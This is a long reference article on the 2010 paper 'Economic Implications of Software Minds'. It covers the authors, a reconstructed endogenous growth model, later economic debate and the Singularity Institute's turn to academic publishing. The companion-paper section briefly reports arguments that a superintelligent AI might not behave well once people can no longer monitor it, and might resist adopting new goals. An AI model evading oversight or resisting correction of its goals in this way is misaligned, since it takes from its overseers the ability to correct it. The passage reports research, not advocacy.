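# Peter Salamon and "Economic Implications of Software Minds" (2010)

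## Who wrote "Economic Implications of Software Minds", and what does a reader need to know first?

"Economic Implications of Software Minds" is a 2010 conference paper by S. Kaas, S. Rayhawk, A. Salamon and P. Salamon about what happens to economic growth once computer programs can do the work of human minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, lists the paper among its own publications and places it in the *Proceedings of ECAP 2010*, published by Verlag Dr. Hut. ECAP is the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. Its eighth meeting took place in Munich from 4 to 6 October 2010, and Klaus Mainzer edited the volume, according to the University of Hertfordshire's record for another contribution, *Software development* (2010). That contribution is six pages long, so this paper may be similarly short.

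In 2010 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Its central worry was an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. Its main approach was to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay the same as it rewrites itself.

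It was a small organization. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff in early 2011. In his notes (Karnofsky 2011), he named four full-time employees and put spending at roughly $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

An economics paper fit this group's research plans. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed several research programmes they hoped to start, including one to model AI risks and the growth of AI with tools from game theory, evolutionary analysis, computer security or economics. They thought the institute was too small to do all this work itself and asked for outside co-authors.

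### The four authors

When Anna Salamon gave her 2009 talk *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the host introduced her as one of the institute's newest researchers. By early 2011 she was a full-time employee earning $36,000 a year and, as Karnofsky recorded, was working with her colleague Carl Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic publications. She also recruited volunteers, and the 2010 call *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* listed her as the contact for applicants.

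Steven Kaas was one of those Visiting Fellows, according to the byline in Yudkowsky and colleagues' paper. Fellows in 2010 were volunteers who came for between a week and three months, and the institute covered their expenses. Kaas also wrote a blog, Black Belt Bayesian, and many epigrams on Twitter. His writing is the main subject of the *Steven Kaas* page on LessWrong, a discussion site whose community overlapped heavily with the institute's.

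Steve Rayhawk's position is less clear. He co-wrote the institute's 2010 statement of aims, but its byline lists no title for him. According to Karnofsky's notes, he received room, board and $1,500 a month, and had been surveying the literature on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. In 2009 he, Anna Salamon and three others had presented a paper on AI forecasting. In its subtitle, they called for a move from "storytelling" to probability distributions.

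The fourth author is probably Peter Salamon, a mathematician at San Diego State University, though the evidence is circumstantial. MIRI prints only the author's first initial, and Peter Salamon's CV gives a count of more than 150 refereed papers without naming them. The name fits, and so does the work, since the paper involves a growth model and he lists "Optimization and Mathematical Modeling" as one of his three research interests. If this is right, he is the only one of the four with no known tie to the institute beyond the paper.

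Peter Salamon came to the United States from Hungary at the age of ten and grew up in Chicago. According to his *Curriculum Vita*, he received his doctorate in chemical physics from the University of Chicago in March 1978, having worked in the research group of the chemist R. Stephen Berry. After a postdoctoral stay in Tel Aviv and a year at Arizona State, he joined San Diego State in 1980 and became a full professor there in 1984. The CV also lists a joint paper with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for his hundreds of collaborators.

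Most of his research is in finite-time thermodynamics, the study of how well a physical process can perform in a limited time. Classical thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a heat engine, but an engine reaches that limit only if it runs infinitely slowly, and then it delivers no power. For an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin, the classical limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50 percent. A standard result in the field is that, in a simple model where the engine leaks no heat, its efficiency at maximum power is 1 − √(300/600), or about 29 percent.

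He also co-wrote a 2002 book on simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to problems with too many possibilities to check one by one. The name comes from the slow cooling of metals. The program makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps every change that improves it. To avoid getting stuck on the first decent answer, it also keeps some changes that make the solution worse, many at first and fewer as a "temperature" setting falls. Deciding how fast to lower the temperature with limited computing time is again a problem about a process with a deadline.

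His one well-known contribution to AI is a 1990 paper with Lars Kai Hansen, "Neural Network Ensembles". A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, and Hansen and Salamon introduced the idea of training several on the same task and combining their answers, for instance by majority vote. If three networks each err on 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on only 2.8 percent of cases. Real networks tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the gain is smaller.

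Peter Salamon does not appear to have said anything in public about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and co-writing one conference paper about growth doesn't show what he thinks about it. It is also unclear who did which part of the paper. The names are in alphabetical order, so they don't indicate who contributed what, and crediting the mathematics to the mathematician would be a guess.

### Software minds

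A software mind is a mind that runs as a computer program. It could be an AI that people designed or a whole brain emulation (also called an upload), which is a program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do what that person could do. Neuroscientists already build software models of particular features of the brain, and Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from the idea of modeling the whole brain this way.

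The two kinds have a great deal in common economically. Training a surgeon takes decades and produces one surgeon, but once a program can do the surgeon's thinking, a second copy costs only as much as the computer to run it. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected this to matter a good deal because they thought the obstacle to powerful AI was software, not hardware. If hardware kept improving in the meantime, there might be a glut of machines to run many copies at high speed by the time somebody wrote the program.

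Speed is a separate advantage from number. In a summary of the case for a rapid transition, Anna Salamon (2011) pointed out that a biological brain works at a fixed pace, whereas a program can move to faster hardware. She concluded that technologies that now take years or decades to improve may not keep to that pace once digital intelligence exists. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast does a decade of thinking in a year, although physical experiments may still take as long as before.

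Copying might also change how minds behave toward one another. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could raise the risk that human values lose out, but could also make global coordination problems easier to solve. Growth models usually ignore these effects and treat the copies as more workers.

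### The economics

Economists describe what an economy can make with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Two inputs matter here. Physical capital (K) is equipment that people have produced in order to make other things: machines, buildings, computers. Human capital (H) is the skill and knowledge that workers bring. A third term, technology (A), measures how much output a given bundle of inputs yields. A simple version is

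Y = A × √(K × H)

where Y is output. The square root gives the two inputs equal weight, which keeps the sums easy. Economists usually give labour more.

When K = 100, H = 100 and A = 1, output is 100. If the workforce stays the same, output rises to 141 with 200 units of machinery, 173 with 300, and 200 with 400. The first extra hundred units add 41, the next 32, and the next 27. Returns diminish because the same people have more and more equipment to look after, so each new piece helps less. If human capital grows along with the machines, returns no longer diminish, and 400 units of each give an output of 400.

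In an ordinary economy, that second route is mostly closed because a country can use part of its output to build machines, but it can't build skilled workers. Machinery therefore grows faster than skill, and returns fall until all saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment. Growth from saving alone then stops. Software minds would open the route, since an investor could buy the skill together with the computer that runs it. As long as saving more than covered wear and tear, the economy could keep growing without any advance in technology.

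All of this depends on the program substituting for a worker. Many forecasts assume a milder role for AI. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek describe a 2016 study by the consulting firm Accenture whose most radical scenario treats AI as a "new factor of production" that complements both labour and capital. A complement makes workers more productive, but they can remain the scarce input, in which case diminishing returns set in again.

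That leaves technology, A. In an exogenous growth model, A rises at a rate the modeller sets, say 2 percent a year. With K and H constant, output in the example then doubles every 35 years, whatever anyone in the economy does. In an endogenous growth model, A rises because of activity inside the economy, usually research. Suppose that 100 researchers raise A by 2 percent a year and 200 raise it by 4 percent. Suppose also that the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research and adjusts the number of researchers each time output doubles.

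When output doubles, spending the same share of it on human researchers hires about the same number of people, because wages rise with output. But if the price of running a copy of a software mind stays the same, the doubled budget pays for twice as many copies. The first doubling of output then takes 35 years, the second 18 and the third 9. The Alignment Forum's *Economic consequences of AGI* describes a loop of this kind, in which better machine intelligence does more and better research into machine intelligence.

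The weak assumption is that research stays equally hard. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that although each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, the easiest improvements come first. Suppose that every doubling of A also doubles the number of researchers needed for a 2 percent gain. The two effects then cancel exactly, and output keeps doubling every 35 years, with or without software minds. If the number needed rises by only 50 percent with each doubling, growth still accelerates, and successive doublings take 35, 26 and 20 years.

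So a fairly small change in one assumption is enough to turn steady growth into runaway growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found the same sensitivity across the models he reviewed, which ranged from conceptual sketches to detailed endogenous growth models. Even slightly increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles the output, tended to produce radical growth.

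## What does the paper's growth model say, and does the argument hold?

Steven Kaas presented the paper at a conference in Munich in October 2010. This account of its model relies on a report of the talk by Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who also spoke there. By Sandberg's account, "Economic Implications of Software Minds" adds one assumption to a well-known growth model by the economist Paul Romer. Above some level of technology, new physical capital also supplies human capital, because a computer that runs a software mind does skilled work. Growth then becomes explosive, and Sandberg remarked that this holds even with diminishing returns. The equations below for the original model are Romer's, but those for the version with software minds are reconstructed from Sandberg's description and may differ in detail from the paper's.

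### Romer's model

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as a stock of designs that firms create for profit. His model includes the number of designs (A), physical capital (K), human capital (H) and physical labour (L), which means abilities such as hand-eye coordination that come with a healthy body.

People can use their human capital to make goods or to do research. If P is the part that goes into production and R the part that goes into research, then, leaving out a constant,

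Y = (A × P)^α × (A × L)^β × K^(1−α−β)

dA/dt = δ × R × A

The exponents α and β set how much skill and physical labour matter to output. In the second equation, dA/dt is the number of new designs per year and δ is the productivity of researchers. A appears on the right because researchers learn from every earlier design, so an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago.

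If δ × R is 0.02, technology grows by a steady 2 percent a year. Moving more human capital into research would raise that rate, but only up to a point, because Romer held the total stock of human capital constant. He did so largely to keep the mathematics simple, but also because people have a limited number of years in which to learn, and their skills die with them.

Romer pointed out that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while copying a design costs almost nothing. He counted software among the things that outlive their makers. His model depends on the distinction between skills and designs, which a software mind blurs because it is a skill that people can copy like a design. Each copy still needs a computer to run on, which explains why the 2010 paper ties human capital to physical capital.

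### Letting capital supply the skill

Suppose each unit of capital now brings a fixed amount of human capital with it, and a constant share of that human capital goes into research. Physical labour stays constant, the economy saves a constant share of output, and equipment never wears out. Let α and β both be 1/3.

P now grows in proportion to K, so capital enters the first equation twice, and output, Y, is proportional to K^(2/3) × A^(2/3). Doubling capital alone raises output by 59 percent. Returns to capital still diminish because the amount of physical labour has not changed.

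In research, R also grows in proportion to K, so the growth rate of technology, which was constant in Romer's version, rises whenever capital grows.

Each stock's growth then depends on the other. Technology grows at a rate proportional to K, and capital grows at a rate proportional to Y/K, which is A^(2/3) / K^(1/3). If capital is high relative to technology, its growth slows and technology's speeds up, and if capital is low, the reverse happens. The ratio of the two growth rates becomes constant when K is proportional to A^(1/2), because both rates are then proportional to A^(1/2). Substituting this into the research equation makes dA/dt proportional to A × A^(1/2), or A^1.5.

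The extra half in the exponent makes technology reach infinity in a finite time. Take dA/dt = 0.02 × A^1.5, with A = 1 at the start. Technology first grows by 2 percent a year, as before, but the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The times of infinitely many doublings add up to 100 years, so A reaches infinity in year 100. Under Romer's original equation, it would have grown about sevenfold by then. Output in this example is proportional to A, so it also reaches infinity in year 100.

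The date means little, since it depends on the starting rate of 2 percent. The infinity can't be literal. In his survey of singularity models, Sandberg compared such results to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. Some factor outside the equations, possibly resources, must limit growth before year 100. Sandberg noted that even if a civilization spreads through space, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. But he also argued that a model can describe growth well for a long time before it fails.

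### Diminishing returns to research

Romer's assumption that each researcher's output rises in proportion to A is strong. He admitted that it makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model." In 1990 he saw no evidence that research opportunities were running out, but he thought theory could not settle the question.

Replacing A with A^φ in the research equation makes it possible to test Sandberg's remark. Romer's case is φ = 1, and lower values mean that research gets harder as technology advances. With α = β = 1/3 and the same initial growth of 2 percent, the reconstruction gives these results:

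| φ | Researchers needed to keep A growing at the same rate each time A doubles | First three doublings of A, in years | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same number | 29, 21, 15 | year 100 |
| 0 | twice as many | 32, 27, 23 | year 200 |
| −1 | four times as many | 35, 35, 35 | never |
| −2 | eight times as many | 38, 45, 54 | never |

In general, K ends up proportional to A^m, where m = (1 + α + β − φ) / (1 + β), and dA/dt is proportional to A^(m+φ). Growth explodes if m + φ is greater than 1, which simplifies to φ > −α/β. So Sandberg's remark holds over a wide range of φ. Growth can still explode even if research becomes considerably harder with each advance, because capital, and with it the number of researchers, builds up faster than technology.

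The range shrinks if each added researcher contributes less than the last. In his post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg himself argued that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, since some insights have to come before others and experiments take time. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 41 percent, which means replacing R with its square root. With α = β, growth then explodes only if φ is above 0. An economy where research gets moderately harder could be above or below that threshold.

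Robots, by contrast, would make explosive growth more likely. The reconstruction leaves physical labour to people, but if software minds could also do this work by operating machines, L would grow along with K. Growth would then explode no matter how low φ was, as long as research continued to scale with the number of minds. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether any essential input stays fixed.

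### What earlier models had already shown

Twelve years before "Economic Implications of Software Minds", the economist Robin Hanson had modelled the idea that machine workers would speed up growth. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, technology improves at a rate set outside the model, and computers can either complement human workers or replace them. At first computers are too expensive to do most jobs, so they take over a few and people do the rest. Wages rise because each job makes the others more valuable. Once computers are cheap enough to replace people generally, wages fall along with the price of computers.

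In Hanson's main example, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and the price of computers halves every two years. Before the switch, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Afterwards it grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months. Growth speeds up mainly because labour now comes from something whose cost is falling quickly and whose numbers can rise as fast as demand. If some jobs remain exclusively human, so that the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, the economy doubles every 27 months.

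Growth of 45 percent a year is very fast but steady. Hanson deliberately kept technology outside the model to show that the effect was large even on conservative assumptions. He also tried a variation in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerated continually.

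Sandberg's survey includes other precedents. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled a community of computer scientists that buys machines to join its own ranks. The machines make computing cheaper, so the community can buy more of them. In the model, the community's size reaches infinity in under five years at one level of spending and in about 21 years at a hundredth of that level. Another model Sandberg described uses capital directly in research and can produce a finite-time singularity even with a fixed population.

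Some historical evidence also supports a loop of this kind. The economist Michael Kremer proposed that more people produce more ideas, which let the land support more people. As Sandberg recounted, Kremer found that population growth had historically been roughly proportional to population, as such a loop predicts. Since about 1970, population growth has fallen below this pattern. Software minds would restore the link between output and the number of researchers.

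The idea that copyable workers could produce explosive growth predates "Economic Implications of Software Minds." The paper's contribution was to put such workers into a standard model in which technology comes from deliberate research, whereas Hanson's variation relied on experience gained as a by-product of production. It also justified including capital in the research equation, because capital runs the researchers. Sandberg had complained of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur." The paper fills only part of that gap, because its software minds become more numerous and get better technology, but the model doesn't represent them becoming smarter.

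### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main objection is that Romer's production function lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another. In the reconstruction, output can rise without limit even though the amount of physical labour is fixed. In a real economy, a shortage of one essential input may hold up everything else.

Aghion, Jones and Jones build this into their model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They divide production into tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with machines doing some and people doing the rest. As machines improve, the goods they make become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, and the tasks left to people become the expensive part of the economy. This pattern is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

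Suppose the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is one half, and people do every task at first. If machines then provide unlimited amounts of half the tasks and all the workers move to the other half, output in this model rises only fourfold. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks, output rises a hundredfold, then stops growing until people become more productive or machines take over more of their work.

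Aghion and his co-authors show that growth in such an economy can settle at a constant rate even as automation nears completion, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In their example, labour still earns about two-thirds of income. They also argue that the same bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

The objection weakens the 2010 argument most when applied to research, because Romer's research equation contains only human capital and existing designs, a form he chose for convenience. Suppose instead that research consists of many tasks with the same elasticity of one half, and that technology grows by 2 percent a year when people do all of them. With φ = 1, unlimited software minds doing half the tasks would raise growth to at most 8 percent a year. If they did 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling would be 200 percent.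 Bottlenecks prevent a finite-time singularity in both cases, but the second case shows that they can still allow extremely fast growth.

The important question is then how quickly the remaining tasks disappear. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to answer it with American data. They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic", and they label the results preliminary.

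In their slower projection, AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the faster one, the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, and incomes become infinite around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but the explosion in incomes comes only when machines take over the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, says even the faster projection is too slow. It puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040 and predicts at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner. This is one blogger's forecast, but it shows how much the projections depend on the pace of automation.

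Other economists and forecasters take the possibility of explosive growth seriously. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Erdil and Besiroglu and a paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek on how automating both research and the production of goods could cause it. Automating both is a demanding condition, but Aghion and his co-authors accept that doing so fully could have this effect. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how close the world will get to full automation, and how soon.

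Another complaint is that the explosion comes from a convenient choice of exponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes this criticism of the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. Once AI replaces all labour, output depends only on things the economy can accumulate. Growth then eventually fades if the exponent on those inputs is slightly below 1, but an exponent slightly above 1 makes output rise ever faster towards infinity.

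The reconstruction of the 2010 model is less fragile than that. Its exponent on capital is 2/3, well below 1, and growth still explodes because capital also does research. In Romer's original model, steady growth is the more delicate case, because it requires φ to be exactly 1. The economist Robert Solow, like Sandberg, warned about slightly increasing returns, but *Strictly Endogenous Growth with Non-renewable Resources Implies an Unbounded Growth Rate* objects that he left out natural resources. Romer's equations and the reconstruction leave them out too. The complaint about fragility still has some force, because nobody has measured φ, or the right elasticity, in an economy where software minds do the research.

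### Who would benefit

Even if the growth argument is right, it doesn't determine who gets the output. In Hanson's model, wages can fall below what a human needs to live on while average human income rises quickly, provided people keep a constant fraction of the capital, so people do well only if they own shares. In the reconstruction, people who do physical work still earn a third of output, but only because the example leaves that work to them, and robots could take that income too.

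It is also unclear whether anyone would own the software minds. Hanson allowed for both machines that people own and autonomous machines that repay the cost of their creation from their wages. An autonomous mind that had repaid its debt could spend the rest of its wages on its own aims. Y would include that spending just as it includes people's spending on food or housing, so Y could grow rapidly even if the future goes badly for humans.

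Slow growth would not guarantee safety either. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottlenecks delay the large economic gains but may make some dangers arrive sooner, because a chain fails when any one link breaks. An AI that excels only at software might add little to total output, but a malicious user could still use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

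## How did the paper fit into the Singularity Institute's turn to academic papers?

"Economic Implications of Software Minds" was one of ten papers that the Singularity Institute's researchers and their co-authors produced in 2010, five of them for the Munich conference. The institute had begun writing for academics at least a year earlier, so the paper came out of that effort rather than starting it.

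The main record is the publication list on MIRI's website. It gives "MIRI" as the publisher of working papers from 2010, so it was compiled or revised after the institute changed its name. It may also be selective. For 2001 to 2008 it has only five items, all by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky: two long essays that the institute published itself and three book chapters. His large collection of online essays on rationality appears only as a later book.

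The institute turned to academic papers in 2009, with four for conferences on computing and philosophy. Two went to that year's ECAP and two to a similar conference in the Asia-Pacific region. They dealt with machine ethics, arms control and forecasting. A fifth paper from that year is a mathematical one on expected utility.

The institute described part of the plan in a spring 2009 recruitment notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*. It wanted people to write papers "to seed academic literatures" on AI risk. Its suggested topics included how fast AI would take off and the "economics of AI software engineering", and it later added that fluency in economics would be a plus.

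At the end of 2009, the institute invited donors to choose which papers to fund. One donor's blog post, *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), reproduced a sample budget. The institute estimated that a typical conference paper cost $4,400, based on 1.25 months of work at $2,400 a month plus $1,400 for fees and travel. At that rate, the five Munich papers would have cost about $22,000, or less than 5 percent of what the institute spent in a year.

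The growth paper started as one of these proposals, under the title "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth". The title fits Sandberg's report that the authors built on Romer's model. The authors wrote it even though no donor earmarked money for it. Several other proposals ran late because skilled writers were harder to find than the institute had expected.

### The singularity track in Munich

The conference was mainly about how people and machines interact. According to the description of the proceedings in *ECAP10* (2010), its sessions also covered information ethics and robot ethics, and one topic was "technological singularity, and acceleration studies". Acceleration studies examine the claim that technological change is speeding up.

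Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, issued the call for papers, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* (Eden 2010). He asked for extended abstracts by 7 May, five months before the meeting. He wanted critical analysis of the evidence for acceleration, past and future predictions, the intelligence explosion, and safe and unsafe AI. He did not explain who would review the abstracts or how. A place in the proceedings is therefore weak evidence that a specialist checked a paper, especially an economics paper at a philosophy conference.

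In a separate abstract, Eden (2010) listed five questions, starting with what the singularity hypothesis claims and whether anyone could refute it. Another was what evidence, for example from "economic theories", pointed to a singularity by 2050. "Economic Implications of Software Minds" comes closest to answering that question, though only partly. A model can show that growth would explode once software minds exist, but it gives no reason to expect them by 2050.

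### The four companion papers

The institute's other papers for the conference were more about AI itself than about the economy. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three reasons why a very intelligent AI might treat people well. It might gain something by doing so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of these was likely to be enough unless the designers worked to bring it about. The blogger Lincoln Cannon, who heard Fox present the argument, summarized it in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). In his summary, an AI benefits from behaving well when others can monitor, punish and reward it, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence. An AI would also have a reason not to adopt kinder goals later, since changing its goals would make it less likely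 to achieve its existing ones.

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked whether intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or depends on many special tricks. If it is simple, human-level AI could come from one conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and then improve quickly. Such an AI might also be easier to understand well enough to make safe. If intelligence depends on many tricks, progress should be gradual. They pointed out that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, as one would expect if evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same structure. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simplicity, and called it "extremely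 preliminary".

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from a common argument that human-level AI will arrive before 2060. According to this argument, computers will be more powerful than brains within a few decades, and the right software will follow within another two decades. Critics usually attack the claim about software. Sandberg gave them some support in *Why early singularities are softer*, where he pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

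But if the software takes a long time to develop, the surplus of hardware that Yudkowsky and colleagues also expected has more time to build up, so the transition need not be gentle. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and the program arrives 20 years after running one copy first became affordable. The same money would then run about 1,000 copies on the first day. An AI that arrives early would have to wait for more hardware. Sandberg therefore thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. The possible responses he mentioned included slowing the improvement of hardware, though he doubted anybody would want to, and speeding up work on brain emulation.

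In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) listed advantages an AI might have over people. It could run on faster hardware, rewrite its own reasoning to remove biases, and copy itself, while people would tend to misjudge it by imagining a human mind. In one of his examples, an AI thinks about 100 million times as fast as a person, doing 25 years of thinking in about eight seconds. That speed depends on his assumption that the brain does far less computing than a detailed emulation of it would need. His paper comes closest to the growth model in one sentence, which cites Hanson for the idea that "copyable workers" could soon dominate much of the economy.

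Kaas and his co-authors took software minds as given and asked what would happen to output. Their question does not depend on whether the minds are benevolent or how they were invented, though the answers to other questions could change the result. If Shulman and Sandberg are right about surplus hardware, the number of researchers might rise tenfold almost at once, before anyone built more machines. Under Romer's research equation, technology growth would then rise from 2 percent to 20 percent a year.

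### Economics among the working papers

Shulman's working paper on emulations and superorganisms is the 2010 paper closest in subject to the growth model. Shulman started from Hanson's prediction that emulations could make the economy double every few weeks or faster, and asked which kinds of emulation would outcompete the others in such an economy.

Shulman began with the fact that a worker's output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom. An employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than about an hour. An employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

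Emulations that care about their own survival would resist. Those that care only about the shared aims of their group would go along with it, which would give them a competitive advantage. As long as an emulation earned more than the rent on its computer, somebody could profit by making another copy, so wages would fall until they barely covered the rent. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for hardware.

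A country could ban the practice, but a rival that allowed it might soon have a much larger economy and army. Shulman imagined a war in which the attacker loses 90 percent of its population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies, so it might be more willing to attack. The copies' reliability could also help keep the peace, since two states that distrust each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies whose loyalties each side had tested.

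This reasoning assumes fierce competition and a supply of emulations that accept deletion. Shulman's evidence for the supply includes a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned toward, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The survey shows how some philosophers think about survival, but it is weak evidence that copies would agree to be deleted many times a day.

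The reconstructed growth model holds fixed the human capital that each unit of capital supplies, but Shulman's methods would keep raising it. Growth would then be even faster, though superorganisms would end up with much of the output.

The institute's four other working papers that year had little to do with economics. One was the statement of aims by Yudkowsky and colleagues. In another, Shulman discussed the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that AIs with very different goals would share certain drives, such as acquiring resources. Nick Tarleton wrote about "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea of giving an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory" is about how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Sorted roughly by main subject, the ten items divide as follows:

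| Subject | Munich papers | Working papers |
|---|---|---|
| Economics of software minds | 1 | 1 |
| How and when AI will arrive | 2 | 0 |
| Dangers of advanced AI | 1 | 2 |
| The values of an AI | 1 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 0 | 1 |

Two of the ten items are about economics, or one if Shulman's paper counts as a study of evolution. Only the growth paper is built around a standard model from academic economics.

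### Why publish at all?

By early 2011, the institute's staff had told Karnofsky that they sought publication to improve their "prestige and engagement with the broader intellectual community", and that getting into traditional journals was one way to prove themselves to outsiders. They were warier of patents and commercial products, because ideas useful for building AI in general might help somebody build a dangerous one, whereas a growth model carried little such risk.

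Karnofsky was not persuaded. He saw few achievements he considered impressive, and he objected that the institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of "questionable relevance". "Economic Implications of Software Minds" presented an economic growth model, but it appeared in the proceedings of a philosophy conference, so it was unlikely to change his mind.

Some people close to the institute doubted that journals were worth the trouble. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who soon became its executive director, argued for publishing in mainstream journals and then collected the objections in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. The objections were that journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise, that journals dislike novelty, that articles on websites seemed to have attracted more attention, and that it might be easier to work with established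 academics and influence what they wrote.

The philosopher David Chalmers is an example of that last route. In 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published *The Singularity*, his 59-page article on the intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010) wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, had spurred him to think further about the subject, and he thanked Shulman and the institute's Michael Vassar for their comments. He observed that most discussion of the singularity had taken place outside universities, including at the institute's workshops, and suggested that the subject's speculative flavour might have put academics off. The institute's contribution to the Munich proceedings was much smaller in scale. Shulman and Sandberg's paper, for instance, is eight pages long.

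Sandberg was more hopeful and left the conference thinking that a research field looked possible, though he had co-written one of the papers and so was not a neutral judge. The institute's own assessment eighteen months later was less positive. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which he quoted Muehlhauser's reaction to a draft. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organizational competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had not yet explained "in clear argumentative writing". The papers were partly meant to explain the institute's arguments.

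### From the conference to mathematics

Eden and several colleagues later edited a book, *Singularity hypotheses*, published in 2012. Eden (2012) acknowledged that many commentators rejected forecasts of this kind as speculative and unfounded, and the editors invited scientists, philosophers and economists to examine them. Four of the 19 chapters after the introduction also appear on MIRI's publication list. In one of these, Muehlhauser and Helm cited Fox and Shulman's Munich paper among the works arguing that an AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous.

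The book has no chapter on the growth model. The table of contents on the volume's web page, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists one chapter with an explicitly economic title, by James Miller, with a reply by Hanson. Miller wrote about the incentives of a business that might bring about a singularity, not about how fast the economy would grow afterwards. Anna Salamon co-wrote a chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, but Kaas, Rayhawk and Peter Salamon are not listed among the contributors.

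The institute's research then became more mathematical. By a rough count, half of the 22 items that MIRI lists for 2013 are on logic or decision theory, with titles such as "Definability of 'Truth' in Probabilistic Logic". The staff were already interested in such problems in 2011, when they told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how a Friendly AI could keep its goal while rewriting itself. That question is about proof and self-reference, so a growth model can't help answer it.

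In his 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky still used economic ideas to examine how much an AI would gain by investing in its own intelligence. But the list has nothing by Kaas, Rayhawk or Peter Salamon after 2010. Sotala returned to the advantages of digital minds in a 2012 journal article. The growth paper was still under development in 2011, and the list contains no later version.

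## How often has the paper been cited, and by whom?

At least two works cite "Economic Implications of Software Minds": a 2012 journal article by Kaj Sotala and a 2012 draft bibliography on AI risk. Both came from people close to the institute, and neither discusses the growth model. This count comes from reading reference lists, not from an index such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, so there may be other citations.

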